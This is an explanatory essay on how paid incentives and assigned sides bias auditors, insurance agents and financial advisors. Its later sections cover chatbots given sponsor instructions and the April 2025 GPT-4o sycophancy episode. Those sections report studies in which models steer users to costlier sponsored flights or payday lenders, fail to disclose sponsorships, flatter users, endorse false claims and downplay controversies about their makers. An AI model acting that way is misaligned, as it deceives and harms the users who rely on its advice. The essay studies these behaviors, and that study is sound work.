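| Buyers' agents' private valuation | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Gap between the two sides | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Gap that the agents' admitted bias would explain | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

By this measure, the agents admitted to about an eighth of their bias in the second experiment and a third of it in the third experiment. Knowing that one is biased does not help much without knowing by how much, since an agent who subtracts $1 million to correct for bias and considers the result fair can still be off by several million dollars.

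The agents also had little idea whether their figures were accurate. They could bet on their private valuation, which doubled the bonus to $6 but required the valuation to be within $1.5 million of the experts'. In the third experiment, 57 percent took the bet, but only 25 percent of all agents were close enough to win it. Their choices were not significantly better than random betting.

Moore and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the agents did not believe their private figures and only wanted to be consistent with what they had said in public. The bets are some evidence against this, because agents who knew their figures were slanted would have had no reason to choose a harder target. The desire to be consistent may still have played some part, and the researchers think it would be stronger in working professionals, who have reputations to keep up.

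### Do small steps make misconduct easier to accept?

None of these experiments tested the gradual part of moral seduction, since the agents took on their role and gave their valuations in a single session. Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested it in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, using payoffs modeled on an auditor's. Their 76 participants looked at pictures of jars of pennies, each holding about $10, and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

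An approver earned 4 percent of any estimate she approved and nothing if she rejected it. The computer checked one decision in ten at random and took away $5 if she had approved an estimate that was too far off. For a $14 estimate that was too far off, the fee was 56 cents and the expected penalty was 50 cents, so an approver who knowingly signed it gained only 6 cents on average.

The abrupt group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, and then the estimates jumped to about $14. The gradual group saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same amount. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical inflated estimates, the gradual group approved 52 percent of them and the abrupt group 24 percent. In a second study with 74 people, the figures were 43 and 12 percent over two rounds. These participants then made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy.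 The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, so the gradual group seemed to have partly come to believe the inflated numbers.

The gradual group may instead have made an ordinary mistake about pennies that has little to do with a decline in ethical standards. All participants learned how much was in three practice jars at the start, but after that nobody told them whether an estimate was right. The abrupt group then saw ten accurate estimates in a row, which would have reinforced what they had learned, while the gradual group saw estimates that rose gradually.

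More seriously, the result has not held up. The website Many Co-Authors records where the data came from in papers that Francesca Gino co-wrote, following challenges to the data in some of her work. In a February 2025 statement there, Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the 2009 paper, which did not confirm the original results. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that Bazerman never had access to the raw data. A failed replication does not show what went wrong with the original, but the paper cannot support the theory when one of its two authors no longer stands by its claims.

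In *The slippery slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) studied people's own cheating instead of their tolerance of other people's. According to the researchers' summary of one experiment, quoted in Big Think, participants solved problems for pay over three rounds. Half of them cheated in the first round, when cheating earned 25 cents a problem, and 60 percent cheated in the last, when it earned $2.50 a problem. Among people who had no chance to cheat until the last round, only about 30 percent did.

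In UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope*, the researchers argue that people excuse a small act by thinking that nobody got hurt or that everyone does it, which makes a slightly worse act feel acceptable. But participants who cheated early may also have learned that they could get away with it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the team prevented cheating in one experiment by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat. That suggests that at least some of the cheating was deliberate, and people who miscount their own score for money usually know what they are doing. An auditor who sincerely finds a client's figures reasonable is not cheating deliberately.

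Other researchers have found the opposite. *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, by the journalist Tom Jacobs, describes four experiments in which people were more likely to act corruptly when the opportunity came all at once than when it built up in steps. One reason may be that people have to excuse a single large transgression only once.

The claim that auditors drift gradually is much less well supported than the claim that taking a side biases their judgment. The studies in which audits got worse over time give some support for drift. But if drift accumulates, forcing companies to change accounting firms should improve audits, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that research on this is mixed. A new firm also knows less about the company, which could cancel out any benefit. The four-year story is still a plausible account of some scandals, but nobody has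 shown that it is the usual one.

### Would a reputation keep auditors honest?

Many economists doubt that widespread bias could persist in auditing, because an auditor's signature is valuable only if investors trust it. An audit firm that approves bad accounts risks lawsuits and the loss of its other clients, so it should want accurate audits and set up its own safeguards against bias. In the economic models that Moore and colleagues criticize, auditors choose between a thorough audit and collusion with the client's managers, and a large enough penalty makes the thorough audit the better choice.

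Moore and colleagues accept that firms have this interest, but they doubt that it is strong enough. An unhappy client is an immediate problem, whereas a lawsuit is unlikely and may be years away. Congress had also reduced the risk of a lawsuit by changing the law in 1995. Before then, investors could recover all their losses from any one party responsible for a fraud, which made a wealthy accounting firm an obvious target. Afterwards the firm was generally liable only for its own share. The firm's interest in its reputation also differs from the career interests of the partner who depends on the account, or of the junior auditor who hopes the client will hire him.

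The researchers also argue that penalties do little to correct a bias that people cannot see. The agents who underestimated their own bias lost a bonus as a result, and presumably would have avoided that if they could. But the bonus was $3, and the researchers say the lack of any punishment for fraud is perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to real professionals. An auditor who fears a lawsuit may check the books more carefully, ask a colleague for a second opinion or refuse the client, and the experiments did not allow for any of these.

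Arthur Andersen had more reason than most firms to protect its name, yet it approved the accounts of Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and later those of Enron and WorldCom. It even had the kind of internal safeguard we would expect from the economists' argument, a Professional Standards Group meant to hold its auditors to high standards. People at the highest levels of the firm overruled the group's recommendations about the Enron account. This is evidence against the argument from reputation, but it does not fit moral seduction neatly either, because the people who overruled the group had already heard its advice.

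## Financial and insurance advisors paid by commission

The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments earned a few dollars at most, and how they were paid did not significantly affect their private valuations. Many insurance agents and financial advisors, by contrast, earn their living from commissions. The company that provides a product pays them when a customer buys it, often a percentage of what the customer pays or invests, so the best product for the customer may not earn the advisor the most. Like an investor reading an audit report, the customer relies on someone who is paid by another party.

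Researchers can test such advice with an audit study, in which they train people to pose as customers. They tell advisors prepared stories that differ in one detail, such as which investments they already own, so the researchers can attribute a difference in the advice to that detail.

### Trained customers in India and Boston

Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, studied life insurance agents in India in this way. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid them high commissions and were strictly dominated, meaning that the customer could have bought something else that was better for her whatever happened. For example, a policy that bundles life cover with savings is strictly dominated if the customer could buy the same cover separately, put the rest of her money in a bank account and always end up with more.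 No attitude to risk would justify choosing such a policy, so the researchers knew that the advice was bad, whereas the lawsuit experiments could not show which side was closer to the truth.

The agents also went along with what uninformed customers already believed, even when it was wrong. They seemed to care more about the premiums customers paid, which determined the commission, than about how much cover the customers needed.

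These agents do not seem sincerely mistaken. An agent who honestly thought one policy was best would presumably recommend it whatever the customer believed. A 2013 draft by Anagol and colleagues also reports that when agents had to disclose their commission on one product, they recommended other products that paid high commissions and had no disclosure requirement. Disclosing a commission does not make a product any worse for the customer, so this looks more like salesmanship than sincere belief.

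The American evidence is more ambiguous. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained customers to financial advisors, who worked in the Boston area according to Washington Monthly's *think twice about that financial advisor* (2012). Some customers claimed to have been chasing returns by buying whatever had recently gone up, which suits advisors because it creates a steady supply of new purchases. Others claimed to hold a lot of their employer's stock, or to hold index funds, which cheaply copy a whole market instead of paying a manager to pick shares. An advisor earns little from either until the customer moves the money.

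The advisors did not correct the customers' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that were profitable for advisors. They encouraged customers to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even on customers who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. But a researcher who hears only the recommendation cannot tell whether an advisor made it for the commission or because he believes that good managers are worth their fees.

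### Variable annuities

*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) examines the American market for variable annuities, retirement products in which an insurer invests the customer's money and later pays an income that depends on how the investments performed. Americans hold over $2 trillion in them. Egan and colleagues report that insurers pay brokers a commission of anywhere from nothing to more than 10 percent of the premium, depending on the annuity. Higher commissions went with worse products, which had higher expenses and drew more customer complaints.

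Annuity sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. This estimate depends on a statistical model because insurers chose the commissions rather than assigning them at random. The response to a proposed rule provides a check. Sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 percent after the US Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard, a legal duty to act in the client's interest, when they dealt with retirement accounts.

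According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, the Department of Labor proposed the rule in April 2015 and published the final version in April 2016, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. Sales of expensive variable annuities fell 52 percent between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, before the rule was final. Sales of all variable annuities fell only 19 percent over the same period, from $32 billion to $26 billion, so a general loss of interest in annuities cannot fully explain the drop in expensive ones.

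Brokers could have sold fewer expensive annuities after the proposal without changing their minds about any of them, because insurers also offered relatively more low-expense products and the firms that employ brokers may have stopped selling some of the expensive ones. The drop in sales therefore doesn't show that brokers had known all along which products were bad. Using their model, Egan and colleagues estimate that the rule made investors better off, even under conservative assumptions.

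### Where advisors put their own money

An advisor who knows that a fund is overpriced can sell it to clients and keep his own savings out of it. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) tests whether advisors do this, using records of Canadian advisors' personal accounts and their clients' accounts. The data covered 3,276 advisors and 488,263 clients at two mutual fund dealers between 1999 and 2013, according to CXO Advisory's summary of a 2017 draft. These advisors had no fiduciary duty under Canadian law, according to Alpha Architect's *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*.

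Most of the advisors invested just as they advised their clients to. They traded frequently, chased returns, diversified too little and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. Passive funds, including index funds, made up 1.2 percent of the average advisor's portfolio and 1.5 percent of the average client's. The advisors' net returns were −3 percent a year, similar to their clients'. This is probably a shortfall against what the accounts' risks would normally earn, not an outright loss, because CXO Advisory describes the researchers as estimating alphas, which measure that difference.

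The advisors continued to invest in expensive funds after they left the industry, which suggests they weren't holding them just to tell clients that they owned them too. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), by the same group and a colleague, found that advisors put clients into similar portfolios whatever the clients' appetite for risk or stage of life. The advisor's own portfolio predicted the client's well. The Indian agents, by contrast, adapted to each client.

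The Canadian advisors may not always have been sincere. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), reports that advisors sometimes made trades that served only themselves, but it attributes most of the variation in what advisors earned to differences in beliefs.

The study also cannot show where the beliefs came from. An industry that makes money from active funds will probably teach its recruits that active funds are good, and people who prefer index funds may never apply or may soon leave. Commissions could then explain why most advisors believe in expensive funds, even if no advisor ever changed their mind because of a particular commission.

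### Learning about the commission before or after judging

In "Bribing the Self", Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen tested whether a commission can change a person's mind. They recruited more than 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to Institutional Investor's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors*. Each participant recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on which one they recommended. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others only after.

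Participants who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to recommend the one that paid them. Everyone knew about the commission by the time they made their recommendation, so anyone willing to mislead the client for money could do so in either group. The effect of timing must come from people who would take the money only if they could first persuade themselves that the recommendation was a good one, which was harder once they had formed a view. The accident experiment in which students learned their role before or after reading the file worked the same way.

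In Carnegie Mellon University's account of the work, Saccardo says that advisors care about seeing themselves as ethical, and suggests delaying information about commissions and leaving less room for ambiguous judgments. Experimenters can easily delay this information, but a working insurance agent knows the commission on each policy before meeting the customer.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, had more than 9,000 participants choose whether, as advisors, to see their commission or information about the products' quality first. They saw both before recommending anything, but seeing the commission first makes it easier for advisors to distort their own beliefs. About 30 percent preferred to see quality first, and over 40 percent preferred to see the commission first, even when they had to give something up to do so. An earlier version of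 the paper, *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?* (2020), notes that the participants included financial and legal professionals.

People did not always get the order they chose, so the effect of the order could be separated from differences between the people who chose each one. Both mattered. Wanting to avoid bias did not help people who then saw the commission first, and people who wanted flexibility could use it only if they saw the commission first.

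This is some evidence against the idea that biased advisors do not notice their bias. An advisor who pays to see the commission first seems to know, at least vaguely, how it will affect her judgment. Some may just have been impatient to know what they would earn, but impatience does not obviously explain why getting the order they preferred changed their recommendations.

In the original experiment in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, the commission was perfectly correlated with the quality of one of the products, according to the registration for a replication by Lai, Wang and Yang (2026). They plan to make commission and quality independent, run the experiment in a laboratory and have participants give advice over several rounds. The trial is due to end in February 2027.

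### Why pay matters here and not for the agents valuing E-Settle

Moore and colleagues measured private valuations, whereas the field studies measure recommendations and sales, which are closer to the agents' public figures that pay did seem to influence. So the field results do not really contradict the laboratory result. An Indian insurance agent might privately value a policy quite accurately and recommend it anyway.

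The sums also differ, since a broker can earn thousands of dollars by selling a high-commission annuity. But even small commissions changed people's recommendations on Mechanical Turk.

Whether the advisor already had a side probably matters more. The agents who valued E-Settle did, and it biased them even on a flat fee, so a commission could only add to the bias. A broker choosing among annuities has no side until the commissions make one product more attractive to him. The participants in "Bribing the Self" likewise had no reason except the commission to favor A or B. This difference would explain why money mattered in one experiment and not in the other, but nobody has tested it directly, and Moore and colleagues' experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of pay.

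Bias could also grow over time, since an advisor who has sold active funds for ten years has had many chances to justify them to himself. Competition may also remove advisors who resist the influence of commissions. Schoar, one of the researchers behind the Boston study, argued in a statement published by Democrats on the House oversight committee that upstanding advisors find it hard to compete when customers are poorly informed, because less honest advisors can win those customers with exaggerated claims. Pay could then shape the advice customers get without changing any advisor's private judgment, and an hour-long experiment would not detect this effect.

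### Chatbots with a sponsor

A business that puts a chatbot on its website usually gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the user does not see. If the business earns a commission on some products, it can include that in the prompt. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what 23 models from seven families, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, do with that information.

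In the main experiment, the model worked as a booking assistant for a travel site. The system prompt encouraged it to favor airlines that had a deal with the site, but did not order it to. A user asked for help with a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had two options with similar schedules, with the sponsored one about twice the price. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a general preference for an airline such as Emirates could not explain the result.

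Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, models recommended it to 64 percent of users whose descriptions suggested they were well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. The expensive flight was always the sponsored one, so the experiment does not show how often models would have recommended it without a sponsor, but few would have had an obvious reason to.

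Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten openly available models, most of them recent, and on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17 to 81 percent. These figures are uncertain because the researchers used another model to identify which flight each reply recommended. When they used three different models for this on the same 1,000 replies, the overall share was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on the model.

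#### Does a bigger commission produce more bias?

Wu and colleagues also told the models how much commission the site would earn and how much money the user had. They then fitted this equation for the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight:

P = σ(α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) / user's wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The second term measures how much the extra cost hurts the user. An extra $700 is 1.4 times the wealth of someone with $500, but a tiny fraction of the wealth of someone with $200,000. The third term is the site's commission in dollars. β and γ measure how strongly the model responds to the user's interests and the site's, respectively.

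Most models responded to the user's wealth. Their response to the commission was less consistent, although Wu and colleagues point out that models that already recommended the sponsored flight most of the time had little room to do so more often. Maier and colleagues ran the same kind of test on GPT-3.5, with 100 trials for each combination:

| Site's commission | User has $500 | User has $5,000 | User has $50,000 | User has $200,000 |
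|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The size of the commission made almost no difference to the models. It mattered much more to human brokers selling annuities, and the obvious reason is that they kept the money. Naming a sponsor to a model is more like assigning a side to the law students. It shifts the answer, and the amount at stake adds little.

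Maier and colleagues also report that their estimate of α for GPT-3.5, 0.81, is close to the original 0.86, but these may be different quantities. They put 0.86 through σ to get a probability of about 70 percent, whereas Wu and colleagues describe their α values, all between 0 and 1, as base recommendation rates. Wu and colleagues' α for Claude 4.5 Opus with extended reasoning is 0.00, which would mean a 50 percent chance on Maier and colleagues' reading, but that model never recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users in the main experiment. The pattern in the table is better evidence that the original finding holds up than the similarity of the two α values.

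#### Disclosure and harmful products

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Many models still brought up the sponsored alternative. GPT-5.1 did so in 81 to 94 percent of trials, depending on the type of user and whether it reasoned first. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average and hid the flight's price 21 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least likely to recommend the sponsored flight in the main experiment, but when it mentioned the sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95 percent of the time.

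Disclosure is even harder to score than recommendations. Two of Maier and colleagues' three judges found a concealed sponsorship in about a third of the replies, while the other found one in only 5 percent. In an early attempt, the judge could see the model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, and wrongly concluded that the model had told the user about them.

A third experiment used a product that would probably hurt the user. Someone in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in 0 to 1 percent of trials, while every other model tested did so at least 60 percent of the time.

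Maier and colleagues report even higher rates, including 200 out of 200 for the two OpenAI models, but they counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply was a warning. They estimate from reading 30 replies that this inflated the count by less than 2 percent, but 30 replies are too few to establish that.

#### Are the models just following instructions?

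The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the experiments show only that models follow instructions, which is usually good. It also says that the cheapest flight is not always the best one and that the users never asked about sponsorship. It is right that the results are not evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users today. But the instructions were only suggestions, and Claude's refusal to promote payday lenders shows that a model can decline to follow them. A travel agent who books the more expensive of two similar flights at her employer's suggestion is also following instructions, but her customer is still worse off.

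Customers seem unlikely to notice when a chatbot steers them toward sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalog, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the products as sponsored. People using the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time, barely more than the 20 percent expected if sponsorship had no effect. People using a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books chose one 61.2 percent of the time. Labeling these books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect, and when the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than 10 percent of participants detected it.

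Users can prompt models to make fewer sponsored recommendations, though. When Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 47 to 1 percent for the ten open models and from 53 percent to zero for the two from OpenAI. The paper's title attributes the drop to the table, but the sentence also told the model which flight to choose. Asking the model to drop the site's persona and act as an independent travel advisor, which is closer to asking a person to be impartial, only reduced the share to 20 percent for the open models.

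Instructions from the site's owner were less effective. When Wu and colleagues changed the system prompt to tell the model to act only in the customer's interest, most models did so more, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often, sometimes over 90 percent of the time.

#### Who pays for the chatbot

An insurance agent who agrees with a customer's mistaken beliefs is more likely to make the sale and earn the commission. Chatbot users, by contrast, often don't pay for the chatbot. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), so about one user in eighteen pays. On a travel site, the site pays for the model, the airline pays the site, and the user may pay neither of them directly. Preference training teaches the model to give users what they seem to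 want, but the system prompt can instruct it to favor the sponsor.

How much a sponsor can influence an answer depends on where the company places the advertising. OpenAI tests advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for some users of its Free and Go plans, while its other paid plans have none, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Google can also place advertisements inside its AI-written search summaries in some markets. Unlike the instructions in Wu and colleagues' experiments, an advertisement below an answer does not change the answer.

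The company that trains the model also has its own interests. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how positively models discuss controversies about different AI companies, and finds that some companies' models, but not others', downplay controversies about the company that made them. The paper leaves open why this happens, and whether the bias could have emerged in training without anyone intending it.

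## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and how preference training rewards agreement

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them noticeably more than the old one, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The change was an unintended result of training, whereas the models in the flight-booking experiments had been told to favor a sponsor.

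OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a Bloomberg example repeated in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder told ChatGPT that they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness. They asked for affirmations celebrating this, and ChatGPT wrote some. The earlier version might have done the same, though, and neither of OpenAI's two posts about the incident reports how much more often the updated model agreed with users.

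### A new reward signal from users' ratings

After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and gives each a weight. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations.

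Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a correction 0.6 and an agreeable answer 0.5, while users' ratings give the correction 0.4 and the agreeable answer 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the correction wins. If users' ratings then make up a fifth of the total:

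- correction = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56
- agreeable answer = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

Training now favors agreement, even though the primary signal has not changed and still has four times the weight.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from April 29, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer when they read it, but a person who acts on bad advice may not find out it was bad until much later. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but neither post demonstrates it, because neither reports training a version without the new signal.

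### What the tests before release showed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. An A/B test, which compared the ratings and usage of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users, also looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test used in the release decision measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

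The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training, and a model that has learned to earn users' approval will do well on a test that measures it. An accounting firm would have a similar problem if it checked its auditors' work by asking clients whether they were satisfied.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company trusted its good metrics over these vague doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

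By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Editing the prompt was faster because it did not change the trained model, but OpenAI evidently did not consider the edit enough.

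OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Memory and newer models

OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. In a related test, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. They sent the messages to 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2, and counted how often each model endorsed a claim it should have corrected or qualified.

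Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models seem to have adapted to the particular user. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

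These results suggest that OpenAI's newer models still lean toward agreeing with the user when given more information about that person. They do not show how often this happens in ChatGPT, because the users were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement. Meta, which ran the test, also competes with OpenAI, though it ran the same test on two of its own Llama models.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

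The usual explanation for sycophancy has two steps. Raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so the reward model learns to score agreement higher. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. The best-known evidence for the first step comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. They found sycophancy in five assistants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had trained with human feedback. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

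To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labeled how the answers differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these labels. It predicted 71 percent of unseen comparisons correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

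Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, other things being equal. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers compared an answer that endorsed the misconception with two kinds of correction. Some of the results are striking:

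- The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. The bare correction gave no reasons, so part of this may be a preference for detail.
- When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher. But for the hardest misconceptions, the endorsement still won 45 percent of the time.
- Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

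The test favored the endorsements, because the researchers had generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that scored highest on an earlier reward model. But the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and had nothing to gain from agreeing with anyone. They were also not allowed to look anything up, so some of them probably chose the sycophantic answer because they could not tell that it was wrong.

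### A weaker signal in newer data

A preference for agreement is a problem only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore used another model to grade about 42,000 examples from three sets of human ratings on how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a sample of 299 answers, the model's grades matched those of the majority of human judges 92 percent of the time.

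The figures below show how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the better answer | Crowdworkers in the role of user | Users of a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
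| Disputed moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often showed the same amount of agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and mostly appears where agreement is appropriate, which is evidence against the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

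That fits two of the datasets better than the third. In Chatbot Arena, users preferred agreement by 23.4 points on invalid claims about morality and relationships, the largest figure the researchers report for any type of claim. The researchers also did not train any models on these ratings, so their conclusion covers only what raters chose. They acknowledge that a model could learn from many deserved agreements that agreement in general is rewarded, and then agree with people who are wrong.

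Chatbot Arena might differ because its voters are ordinary users comparing answers to their own prompts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that raters favor agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to choose the answer that agrees with it. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only suggestive. If the conjecture is right, the thumbs-up button is a particularly risky source of training data, because the people pressing it are always rating answers to their own prompts.

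### From ratings to scores

Under the standard formula for reward models, an answer that wins 60 percent of its comparisons against another leads it by about 0.41 points. Shapira and colleagues prove that when raters' choices fit this formula, agreeing answers get a higher average score than correcting ones if and only if their average lead is positive.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose they win 60 percent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, a lead of 0.41 points. In the tenth, the agreement is absurd and wins only 1 percent of the time, a deficit of 4.60 points. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons overall, but their average lead is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher. Raters who mildly prefer agreement can therefore still produce a sound reward model if they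 firmly reject the worst cases.

### From scores to behavior

The main theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* covers the second step. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common form of preference training.) When a user's message states a false belief, the model before preference training agrees with probability p and otherwise corrects the user. The reward model gives each possible answer a score r.

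With the usual penalty for moving too far from the earlier version of the model, the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimization. It then divides the results by a single number, Z, so that they add up to 1. A larger β moves the model further toward high-scoring answers.

Let m1 be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers and m0 its average over the correcting ones. Then Z = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0, and the new probability of agreeing is p × m1 / Z. Subtracting the old probability, p, and simplifying gives:

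increase in agreement = p(1 − p)(m1 − m0) / Z

Agreement becomes more common when m1 is larger than m0 and less common when m1 is smaller. Optimization strengthens a bias already present in the scores but does not create one.

Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, every correction scores 0, and β is 1. Then m1 is e, or about 2.72, and m0 is 1. If the model originally agreed 30 percent of the time, Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1, or about 1.52. Agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 0.24, to about 54 percent. If the model originally agreed only 2 percent of the time, agreement rises by about 3 points, to roughly 5 percent.

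The difference comes from p(1 − p), which is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same answer. A model that is sure of its answer rarely produces the agreeing reply, so training has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues say that such confidence effectively eliminates the problem.

This depends on how strong the optimization is. The formula also implies that training multiplies the odds of agreement by m1/m0, whatever p was. In the example that means multiplying by 2.72 in both cases, and with a β of 5 it means multiplying by about 148:

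| Agreement before training | After, with β = 1 | After, with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 2% | 5% | 75% |

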